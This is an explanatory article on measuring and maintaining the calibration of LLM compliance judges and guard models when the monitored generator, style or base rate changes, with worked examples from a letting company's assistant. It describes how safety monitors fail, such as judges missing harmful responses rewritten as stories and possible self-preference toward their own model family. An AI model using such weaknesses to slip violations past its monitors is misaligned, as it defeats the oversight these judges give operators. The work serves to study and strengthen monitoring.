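# Keeping a language-model compliance judge calibrated when the judged model, language or setting changes

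## What it means for a compliance judge to stay calibrated

A compliance judge is a language model that reads the output of another model, called the generator, and decides whether that output breaks a written rule. Companies use these judges to monitor chatbots and other AI systems that produce more text than people could check by hand. Besides a verdict, the judge usually gives a score between 0 and 1, which its operators would like to read as the probability that the output breaks the rule. The judge is calibrated if its scores match how often the rule is actually broken, so that of the outputs scored 0.80, about 80% break it.

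Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, call calibration "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge". Checking a judge's calibration means collecting outputs, having people label them, and comparing the labels with the judge's scores. Those outputs come from a particular generator, on particular subjects, in a particular language. If the company later replaces the generator or starts serving customers in Spanish, the old comparison no longer describes the outputs being scored.

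The same judge can be much better calibrated on one benchmark than on another. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked judges to pick the better of two answers and state how confident they were. For one judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and extra training for judging, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points on JudgeBench but less than 1 point on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' difficulty. Stated confidence tends to be too high, they explain, but on an easy benchmark the judge is nearly always right, so high confidence is about right too.

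A letting company, for example, has a support assistant that answers tenants' questions about deposits, repairs and notices to leave. The assistant's one rule is that it must not give individual legal advice. "Many places require landlords to return a deposit within a fixed period" is general information and complies. "Your landlord has missed the deadline, so you should sue for the full amount" breaks the rule. A judge scores every reply, and the company's lawyers label a sample by hand, 1 for a violation and 0 for a compliant reply. The base rate is the share of replies that really break the rule.

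### How a reply gets its score

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. That gives a direct way to get a score. The company asks the judge "Does this reply give individual legal advice? Answer yes or no", takes the probabilities at the position where the answer goes, and ignores every token except the forms of "yes" and "no". Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, write the result as

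score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where each P adds up all the tokens that express that verdict. Suppose the judge puts 0.56 on "Yes", 0.04 on "yes", 0.15 on "No" and the remaining 0.25 on other words. The score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

The judge in that study decided whether answers to maths problems were correct. The same calculation works for guard models, which are language models trained to detect harmful requests and replies. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, apply it to whichever pair of words a guard model uses, such as "safe" and "unsafe". In *Granite Guardian* (2024), "Yes" means unsafe, so it is important to check which word counts as the violation. A prompt in *AdaGuard* (2026) is closer to rule compliance because it gives the model a numbered list of policies and requires exactly one token for each,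 "Compliance" or "Violation". *AdaGuard* samples these verdicts to estimate how hard each case is, but the probability of "Violation" at each line would also work as a score.

Token probabilities are getting harder to obtain. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return the 20 most probable tokens at each position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models have never had it. Even where the probabilities are available, they may be useless. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against source texts and return its verdict in JSON. On three public benchmarks, at least 99.4% of the answer probabilities were above 0.999, and they separated right verdicts from wrong ones about as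 well as chance, or worse.

Alternatively, the judge can write a number. Afrin and Shihab told their judges to output only a number between 0.0 and 1.0 for how correct an answer was, took the first number in the response, and substituted 0.5 when there was none. One small judge gave no number on 20.6% of items. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved the overall failure rate between 1.8% and 10.7%. The question "How correct is this answer?" also elicits a degree of correctness, and its compliance counterpart, "how badly does this reply break the rule?", elicits severity. A judge can be certain that a reply breaks the rule and still consider the violation mild. If the score is supposed to work as a probability, the company should ask for the probability that the reply gives individual legal advice.

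Written scores long had a worse reputation than token-based scores, but Hsiao argues that they deserve a better one with newer models. In the GPT-5 generation, how well written scores matched human ratings of summaries depended less on how much the raters agreed with each other than it did for token-based scores. But the prompt mattered a good deal. On a benchmark that tests whether a text is faithful to its source, adding a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and a request to argue both sides before deciding cut calibration error from 11.2% to 4.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4.

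Token scores are no steadier. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to quiz and exam questions and measured the probability of those same answers after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. These models were rating their own answers, not someone else's as a judge does, but the same mechanism applies to judges. A calibration is specific to the whole scoring procedure, which includes the model version, the prompt, the position where the software reads the probability, and the parsing rule. A company that rewords the judge's prompt therefore has to calibrate it again, as it would a new judge.

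### Measuring calibration on ten replies

Suppose the letting company's lawyers label ten replies, and the judge's scores happen to take only three values.

| Score | Replies | Violations | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share of violations against the judge's score. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.10 lies above the diagonal because violations are more common than the score implies, and the points for 0.60 and 0.90 lie below it because violations are less common than those scores imply.

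Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of replies in each group:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.23 = 0.14.

Ten replies are far too few to test calibration. If a perfectly calibrated judge gave three replies a score of 0.90, at least one of them would still be compliant 27% of the time.

Real scores take many values, so analysts sort them into bins, and the choice of bins affects the ECE. If the replies at 0.10 and 0.60 share a bin, the ECE falls to 0.10, because one group's scores are too low and the other's are too high, so the errors partly cancel. With all ten replies in one bin, it falls to 0.04. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) remove this choice by fitting the best non-decreasing curve to the labels, which merges neighbouring groups only where the observed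 share falls as the score rises. In the table, the shares already rise with the score, so no groups merge.

ECE can be low even when a judge's scores don't separate replies that break the rule from replies that don't, however the bins are chosen. Four of the ten replies break the rule, so a judge that gave every reply a score of 0.40 without reading it would have an ECE of zero. Recalibration can cause the same problem in practice. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had models rate texts for qualities such as politeness and formality, then corrected the models' confidence with standard recalibration methods. ECE often fell from above 0.400 to below 0.030, largely because the corrected numbers all clustered near the overall success rate. They were right on average but gave the user almost no information about any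 particular text.

The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between score and label, is less likely to mislead. A violation scored 0.90 contributes (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01, and a compliant reply scored 0.90 contributes 0.81. Over the ten replies the contributions sum to 2.20, for a Brier score of 0.220. Log loss takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the true label, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A compliant reply with a score of 0.999 adds almost 1 to the Brier sum and 6.9 to the log-loss sum. A score of exactly 1 would add infinity, which is why Afrin and Shihab keep scores at least a millionth away from 0 and 1. Both measures are proper scoring rules. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities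 match the true frequencies.

| Scores for the ten replies | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 0.14 | 0.220 | 0.666 |
| 0.40 for every reply | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Observed shares (0.20, 0.50, 0.67) | 0 | 0.197 | 0.580 |

The judge has a worse ECE than a constant prediction but scores slightly better under the proper scoring rules. The last row replaces each score with the share of violations in its group and does best on every measure. Those results are too optimistic, because the corrections are evaluated on the same ten labels used to compute them.

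*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) expresses the Brier score as miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the scores separate violations from compliant replies), plus the uncertainty that the base rate alone creates. For the ten replies, that is 0.023 − 0.043 + 0.240 = 0.220. Recalibration can remove the 0.023, but relabelling the scores cannot improve the discrimination term, because it depends on what the judge can distinguish.

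Most published calibration figures can't be applied directly to a compliance judge, because they measure confidence in the verdict, whether that verdict is "violation" or "compliant". A violation score of 0.10 therefore counts as 90% confidence in "compliant". Suppose a judge scores half the replies 0.90 and half 0.10, and 80% of the first group and none of the second are violations. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time at 90% confidence, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But as violation probabilities, both scores are ten percentage points too high.

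The nearest evidence is not encouraging. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on whether a generator's replies were harmful and found average ECEs from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several of the models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. Harmfulness is broader and more familiar than a company's own rule, so a compliance judge could do better or worse. A buyer can't look the figure up either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent models in nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

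### Ranking, scores and totals

A judge can rank replies well even if its scores are poorly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant reply, with a tie counting as half. The ten replies include 4 violations and 6 compliant replies, which makes 24 pairs of one violation and one compliant reply. The judge gets 17.5 of them right, for an AUROC of 0.73.

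A recalibration map is a function that turns raw scores into corrected ones. Replacing the scores 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 with 0.20, 0.50 and 0.67 removes the calibration error on these ten replies, while replacing them with 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 raises it to 0.54. The AUROC is 0.73 in both cases because both maps are strictly increasing. If a map g is strictly increasing, g(s) is greater than g(r) exactly when s is greater than r, so every pair keeps its order and every tie stays a tie. Afrin and Shihab conclude that good ranking is compatible with both excellent and terrible calibration, and so is evidence for neither. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier are simple maps that adjust a score's log-odds. Both are strictly increasing, so they don't change the ranking.

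For some jobs, ranking is enough. If the lawyers read the 50 replies with the highest scores each day, applying a strictly increasing map to the scores won't change which replies they read. Gulati and Wunder make this point about review budgets in general. Calibration matters once the company relies on the value of a score, such as when it blocks every reply above 0.80 or tells the regulator that a reply with a score of 0.30 had a 30% chance of breaking the rule.

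A judge can rank texts well and still be poorly calibrated. Among the models that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini ranked texts most like human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.605, but its written confidence had a calibration error of 0.466. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had a rank correlation of 0.427 and a calibration error of 0.180 when confidence was taken from token probabilities. Its error with written confidence was 0.459, so part of the difference between the models comes from how the researchers extracted confidence. A judge can also classify well and be poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues found that the guard model WildGuard had an expected calibration error of 34.9% on user requests designed to slip past safeguards, even though it scored 92.8% on F1, a standard measure of classification quality.

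The company may care less about single replies than about the base rate, the share of all replies that break the rule. For the ten replies, the base rate is 40%, the judge's average score is 44%, and the judge flags 50% of replies at a cut-off of 0.50. A calibrated judge's average score equals the base rate, so a mismatch proves miscalibration. A match proves very little, because scores that are too high in one place and too low in another can average out. Afrin and Shihab state that calibration error is always at least as large as the distance between the average score and the base rate. Here the distance is 0.04 and the error is 0.14.

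The share of replies a judge flags can differ from the true violation rate. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of true violations) and a specificity of 90% (it passes 90% of compliant replies) flags 26% of replies when 20% are violations. When only 5% are violations, it flags 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and most of those flags are false alarms. An accurate estimate of the violation rate therefore needs a correction for the judge's errors.

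### Label, covariate and conditional shift

The source is the set of replies that the lawyers labelled when they first checked the judge, and the target is the set of new replies to which the company now applies the same judge. How calibration changes from source to target depends on what has changed between them.

Under label shift, the base rate of violations changes, but violating and compliant replies each look as they did before. For example, the letting company updates its assistant and violations fall from 20% of replies to 5%, but the remaining violations are of the same sort as before. The judge scores each reply separately, without information about how common violations are, so it keeps giving the same scores to the same kinds of text.

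Those scores are now too high. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 source replies are violations, and the judge gives a score of 0.80 to 400 of them and to 100 of the 8,000 compliant replies. The score is exactly right for the source, because 400 of the 500 replies that get it are violations. In 10,000 target replies, there are only 500 violations and 9,500 compliant replies. If the same fraction of each group scores 0.80, that comes to 100 violations and about 119 compliant replies. A team that pulls those replies will expect 80% to be violations, but only about 46% will be.

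The general rule uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The log-odds of a calibrated score are the log-odds of the base rate plus a term for the evidence in the reply. Label shift leaves the evidence alone and moves only the base rate, so every score's log-odds move by the same amount:

ln(0.05 / 0.95) − ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −2.94 + 1.39 = −1.56 (before rounding the parts).

The log-odds of 0.80 are 1.39. Subtracting 1.56 leaves −0.17, which converts back to a probability of 0.46.

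| Calibrated score at a base rate of 20% | Correct score at a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 |

A raw score of 0.95 now means what 0.80 used to mean. The correction is strictly increasing, so it doesn't change the ranking of replies. Under pure label shift, sensitivity and specificity don't change either. The correction requires knowing the new base rate, and it assumes that violations look as they did before, which is a strong assumption about a new generator. For example, an update that stops the blatant violations ("you should sue") but leaves the subtle ones changes what a typical violation looks like as well as how many there are.

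Covariate shift is a change in the mix of replies, while the chance that any given reply breaks the rule stays the same. Suppose the judge gives a score of 0.60 to certain replies about deposits, of which 40% are violations, and to certain replies about eviction notices, of which 80% are. In the source, the two kinds are equally common at that score, so 60% of them together are violations and the judge looks calibrated. Then a change in the law brings many more eviction questions, and nine in ten of the replies at 0.60 are about eviction. Now 76% are violations. The judge looked calibrated before only because it overestimated violations in deposit replies and underestimated them in eviction replies by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab warn that reliability diagrams that pool several subjects can hide errors that cancel in this way. If the judge had scored these deposit replies 0.40 and these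 eviction replies 0.80, it would have stayed calibrated under the new mix.

Conditional shift occurs when the same score corresponds to a different chance of violation and neither a new base rate nor a new mix explains the change. The company's old assistant wrote "this is not legal advice" when it was about to stop at general information. Its replacement writes the same sentence and then tells the tenant to withhold next month's rent. The judge treats the disclaimer as a sign of compliance and gives such replies a score of 0.30. Of the replies with that score, 30% were violations under the old assistant and 70% are under the new one, even though the topics and the overall base rate are the same. The rule can change too. If the lawyers decide that working out a tenant's deadline now counts as individual advice, the same reply can go from compliant to violating.

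Whether a change counts as covariate or conditional shift depends on how much detail the description of a reply includes. If it includes only the topic, the misused disclaimer is a conditional shift. If it includes the full text, the misused disclaimer is a covariate shift, because the source contained no replies of that kind, and reweighting the old replies cannot correct for it. In both cases, the old labels give the company no information about such replies.

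### Two targets that look the same

The company cannot always spot a miscalibrated judge by watching its scores or checking the base rate now and then. Afrin and Shihab show this with a small counterexample. Their study concerns whether answers are correct, but the construction works for any yes-or-no label.

Suppose a judge gives half of the replies a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In the source, 25% of the replies scored 0.25 and 75% of those scored 0.75 are violations, so the judge is perfectly calibrated and the base rate of violations is one half. The judge then scores two targets of 200 replies each.

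| | Violations among 100 replies at 0.25 | Violations among 100 replies at 0.75 | Base rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 25 | 75 | 50% | 0 |
| Target B | 75 | 25 | 50% | 0.50 |

Target A behaves just as the source did. In target B, the higher score goes with the lower observed share. The share is 0.75 at a score of 0.25 and 0.25 at a score of 0.75, a gap of 0.50 at both. The histogram of scores is identical in A and B, the average score is 0.50 in both, and the base rate matches the source in both, so a dashboard that tracked all three would show no change.

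Few judges' scores will be reversed so exactly. But suppose the judge's scores have lost all connection with the new generator's violations, so that half of the replies at each score are violations. The histogram and the base rate again match the source exactly, and the calibration error is 0.25. These targets differ in how the violations are spread across the scores, which the lawyers can see only by labeling new replies and comparing each label with the score of the same reply.

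## How calibration changes when the judged model is newer or different

Suppose the letting company replaces the model behind its assistant but keeps the same judge, prompt and rule. Labelling outputs from several generators and computing the judge's calibration error separately for each shows directly how far the old scores can go wrong. Liu and colleagues did this in 2024 for nine guard models. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because every model they used is old, but calibration error per generator is still the right quantity to measure.

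### Calibration error by generator

The outputs were responses to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model past its safeguards, from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. People labeled whether each response was harmful. Ten generators supplied enough responses to analyze separately, 540 in all. The guard judged general harmfulness, and the error concerns its confidence in its verdict. The last two columns give the average of the ten generators' errors and the error on the whole set pooled together.

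| Guard model | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Average of ten | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 10.5% (Llama2) | 49.4% (Solar) | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 5.8% (Qwen) | 39.4% (Zephyr) | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 17.1% (Qwen) | 36.5% (Koala) | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.2% (Solar) | 40.8% (Llama2) | 31.4% | 21.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 17.4% (Qwen) | 36.3% (Starling) | 27.6% | 12.1% |
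| HarmBench-Llama | 6.4% (Qwen) | 26.7% (Koala) | 20.1% | 27.1% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 3.0% (Qwen) | 30.1% (Solar) | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| MD-Judge | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) | 21.2% | 12.9% |
| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) | 19.8% | 13.1% |

Llama-Guard, Meta's first guard model, had a calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) of 10.5% on responses from Llama2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. If the error on Solar was entirely due to overconfidence, Llama-Guard judged at most about half of Solar's responses correctly. Testing it only on Llama2's responses would not have revealed this.

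Some of the error is noise, because each generator supplied only 33 to 69 responses. In a bin of n responses, each of which a perfectly calibrated guard gets right with probability p, the expected gap is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Liu and colleagues divided confidence from 0 to 1 into 15 equal bins. Confidence in a two-way verdict never falls below 50%, so only the top eight bins can contain responses. If a perfectly calibrated guard's confidence on Solar's 45 responses were spread evenly over those eight bins, each would contain about six responses, and the guard's expected ECE would be about 13%. If nearly all the responses sat at 95% confidence, its expected ECE would be under 3%. With evenly spread confidence, the expected ECE would be about 15% for the generator with the fewest responses and about 11% for the one with the most.

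So chance can't explain the 49.4%, but it might explain a good part of the 10.5%. It could also explain all of MD-Judge's 12-point range. Ten samples this small would often produce a range that wide even if the guard were equally well calibrated on all of them. Llama-Guard's 39-point range is the largest of the nine, and the median range is 20 points.

The last two columns show how a pooled check can mislead. Aegis-Guard-Permissive's error averages 27.6% across individual generators but is 12.1% on the whole set. The gap could arise because errors in opposite directions on different generators cancel when pooled, or because sampling noise shrinks as the sample grows, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. HarmBench-Llama's error is higher on the whole set than its average across generators, although with fixed bins pooling can only lower the error or leave it unchanged. The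 whole set includes about 60 responses from generators with too few responses to analyse, but these would need an ECE above 90% to explain the difference, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong.

No generator was uniformly hard to judge. Seven of the nine guards did best on Qwen, but Llama-Guard did best on Llama2 and worst on Solar, and Aegis-Guard-Defensive did the opposite. Base rates may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of each generator's responses were harmful, but few of Llama2's may have been, since eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 there and F1 falls when violations become rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Llama-Guard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive also lean in opposite directions. When the researchers replaced both the request and the response with a blank space, Llama-Guard gave a 73% probability of "safe"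 and Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave 29%. A guard that leans towards "safe" will look well calibrated where harm is rare but badly calibrated where it is common.

If that explanation is right, some of the spread between generators is label shift, which is the easiest kind of shift to correct. But it can't account for all of the spread, because Llama-Guard3 is even more biased towards "safe" on blank text, at 99%, and its error on Llama2 was no lower than its average.

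Liu and colleagues point instead to training data. The Aegis guards were trained on responses from one model, Mistral, and the Llama-Guard series on responses from Meta's internal Llama models. WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers were trained on a wider mix. These three do have lower average errors across the ten generators, at 19% to 20%, against 25% to 32% for the others. But the HarmBench classifiers had an advantage, because their developers had used the same set of responses for validation. Even with the wider mix, calibration still depended on the generator. HarmBench-Mistral's error ranged from 3.0% on Qwen to 30.1% on Solar, and temperature scaling barely narrowed such differences.

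Guard models have improved since then, but they remain miscalibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reported an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards tested. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average, 8.8%. It computes the log-probability of the response's words given that the response is safe and given that it is unsafe, then converts the difference into a score, whereas the other guards predict a verdict. The conversion assumes that half of all responses are unsafe, so a different base rate would require the log-odds correction described earlier. These averages are taken across benchmarks, some of which contain only user requests, rather than across the models that generated the responses. They therefore measure how miscalibrated the scores are in general, but not how calibration changes when a company changes its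 model.

### Accuracy on stronger generators

Companies usually replace a generator with a more capable one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects a judge's accuracy, but not its calibration. The judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same olympiad-style maths problem. Both answers came from the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing the better model's style.

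The researchers split the generators into two groups by how often they solved the problems. The weaker group, which included Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, succeeded 17% to 26% of the time, and the stronger group, which included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, 42% to 50%. The researchers then trained three models as judges on the weaker group's answers, each in three ways, for a total of nine settings. The methods were supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate good judgments, direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches it to prefer good judgments to bad ones, and the two combined. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

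| Judge and training | Accuracy on weaker generators | Accuracy on stronger generators | Change | Gain from retraining | Change in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | −4.1 | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | −5.5 | +7.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | −3.2 | +4.0 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | −4.0 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
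| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | −1.6 | +4.3 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | −3.5 | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | −3.2 | +4.4 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.6 |

All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger generators, by 3.6 percentage points on average. The same three models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the same switch without any training as judges, so the drop doesn't show that the judges' training had gone out of date. Both tests used the same problems, so the stronger generators' answers must have been harder for these models to compare.

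The gain from retraining is better evidence that a judge's training becomes outdated, because both judges are tested on the same answers. Judges trained on the stronger generators beat those trained on the weaker ones in every setting, by an average of 4.1 points. When these newer judges were tested on the weaker generators, they lost only 1.6 points on average, and one of them improved (last column of the table). They scored an average of only 1.1 points below judges trained on the weaker generators. So a company that still runs an old assistant alongside a new one loses little by retraining its judge on the new one.

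Another option, which takes less compute, is to train the old judge a little more on the new answers. When Singh and colleagues updated three judges this way, the judges were 3.7, 4.3 and 3.7 points less accurate on stronger generators than judges trained from scratch. One of them, Ministral-8B, had gained nothing from the extra training. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that such updates make retraining from scratch largely unnecessary for assessing stronger generators.

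It is hard to say how much of this carries over to compliance. The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields including law, ranging from 0.1 to 1.8 points in six settings. Retraining still improved results there by 1.3 to 4.4 points. On the maths problems, new questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new generators did. The judges were about 5 points less accurate on unfamiliar problems than on new answers to problems from their training. A new assistant that also attracts new kinds of question may therefore reduce a judge's accuracy more than the change of model alone would.

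A loss of accuracy becomes a calibration problem if confidence doesn't fall with it. If a judge was calibrated on the old outputs and loses four percentage points of accuracy on the new ones while its confidence stays the same, its calibration error on the new outputs is at least four points. Singh and colleagues didn't record confidence, so we don't know whether their judges' confidence fell as the answers got harder.

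### Ranking on a new generator's outputs

A recalibration map can correct scores that are too high or too low, but it can't help if the judge no longer ranks violations above compliant outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges come close to this failure. The study put 100 HarmBench requests to four open generators, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B, using several ways of eliciting harmful responses. It then compared the verdicts of four safety judges with human labels. People rated each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful, even if the response's instructions wouldn't work.

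For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 responses so that half were harmful within every combination of generator and elicitation method. Differences between generators therefore can't come from their base rates. Averaged over the judges, accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy also varied by generator, with the HarmBench judge right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Some combinations had little more than 100 labelled responses, so a 13-point gap is only suggestive.

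The AUROC figures are more worrying. The judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on how the researchers had elicited them. The lowest figure is slightly worse than chance, and neither a new cut-off nor a strictly increasing recalibration map can raise it.

But these figures don't describe how the judges would perform in deployment, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed the cases that are easy to judge. It was a sensible choice, since most responses were obvious refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget on cases where everyone agrees.

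Suppose a generator produces 1,000 responses. StrongREJECT passes 900, all of them harmless, and flags 100, half of which are harmful. A second judge also passes the 900, with low scores, but on the 100 flagged responses it gets 55 right and has an AUROC of 0.55, little better than chance. On all 1,000, its accuracy is 95.5% and its AUROC is 0.98.

The filter also hides errors, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed. Any harm it missed is absent from the data, so the other judges' overall sensitivity is unknown. The 95.5% also shouldn't be too much comfort to a company that acts only on high scores, because it will be acting on the flagged responses, and the judge's scores mean very little among those.

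The paper's sample counts are inconsistent. It gives the number of human labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first matches the sum of the two batches it describes (2,370 and 4,272). It also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total, but they are 22%. The percentages for harmful and harmless responses were probably swapped, since the paper says elsewhere that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises. If so, nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless by the human standard.

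Checking the first judge against a second is a poor substitute for human labels on a new generator's outputs, because the judges in the study tended to be wrong about the same responses. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on responses that all the others had got wrong. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. This overlap would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, because the study selected responses that had fooled StrongREJECT.

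### Why a new generator changes what a score means

Models differ in writing style, and a change of style alone can alter a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. Human annotators labeled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed at least 99% of the time.

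Three of the four judges missed more harmful responses when the responses were rewritten as stories. The HarmBench judge missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 as stories, a rise of 0.24 in its false negative rate. ShieldGemma went from 25 misses to 35, and WildGuard from 1 to 6. The fourth judge, Llama Guard 3, raised 9 false alarms instead of 6. Bullet points made all four judges very slightly more accurate. So a new style doesn't always make a judge less accurate, and a company can't tell in advance which way it will shift the scores.

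This is nearly pure conditional shift, since the content, labels and base rate all stayed the same. Before the rewriting, 6 of the 45 responses that the HarmBench judge passed were harmful (13%). Afterwards, 18 of the 61 it passed were harmful (30%). The judge also raised fewer false alarms on the stories, 7 instead of 11, so the style seems to have made it more likely to pass any response, harmful or not. If the scores all dropped together, a recalibration map fitted on stories could raise them again. Eiras and colleagues report only verdicts, so readers can't check whether the ranking of the responses stayed the same.

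The length of a reply may also matter. Lek and colleagues padded user requests with harmless filler and moved the telling phrase around. Several guards did much worse when the phrase came early in a long text. The study tested requests rather than replies, but a new assistant that writes longer answers could expose the same weakness. If the assistant gives legal advice in the first sentence and then adds five paragraphs of general information, the judge may miss the advice.

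Another cause is that the request affects the judge's verdict on the reply. Liu and colleagues gave the three Llama-Guard models 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, each with a blank space in place of the response. A blank can't be harmful, so the request should have made no difference. Yet Llama-Guard3's average probability of "safe" was 63% after safe requests and 16% after unsafe ones. Lek and colleagues later tested for the same effect and found that the request changed the decision in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guards, and in 6% for LLaDA-Guard.

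If part of the judge's score comes from the question, this does little damage while the generator stays the same, because risky questions do lead to more violations and the calibration accounts for that. It becomes a problem when the generator improves. Suppose a tenant asks, "Should I sue my landlord?" The old assistant often answered with advice, so a high violation score was about right. The new one explains how small claims work in general and suggests a solicitor. The part of the score that comes from the question doesn't change, so the scores fall by less than the violations do.

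Judges may also treat outputs from their own model family differently. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models can recognize their own outputs and are biased towards them, and other research which found that models often struggle to judge their own answers. A compliance judge with such a bias would score violations by models in its own family too low. A company that moved its assistant to the judge's family would then see fewer flags and might mistake this for better behaviour.

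Self-preference can't explain the losses in Singh and colleagues' study, because no judge evaluated answers from its own model family. An earlier version of the study, *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025), lists the generators used for each judge. The Llama judge evaluated answers from Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, and the two Mistral judges evaluated answers from Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. All three lost accuracy on the stronger group.

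Liu and colleagues' results by generator don't show a clear family effect either. Llama-Guard and Llama-Guard2 were much better calibrated on Llama2 than on the average generator, but Llama-Guard3 was about the same and HarmBench-Llama was slightly worse. Even a consistent pattern would be hard to interpret, since Llama2's responses may have been easier to judge. A proper test needs judges from at least two families. Suppose a Llama judge misses 20% of the violations written by a Llama assistant and 10% of those written by a Qwen assistant. If a Qwen judge misses the same shares, the Llama assistant's violations are harder to spot and neither judge favours its own family. If the Qwen judge instead misses 10% of the Llama assistant's violations and 20% of the Qwen assistant's, self-preference is the likelier explanation.

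A final possible explanation is that a more capable generator might make mistakes too subtle for the judge to see. The maths results fit this, since even untrained judges did worse on stronger generators. But after retraining on the stronger generators' answers, the judges were more accurate on those answers than on the weaker generators' in eight of the nine settings, so much of their apparent lack of ability was due to unfamiliarity with the answers.

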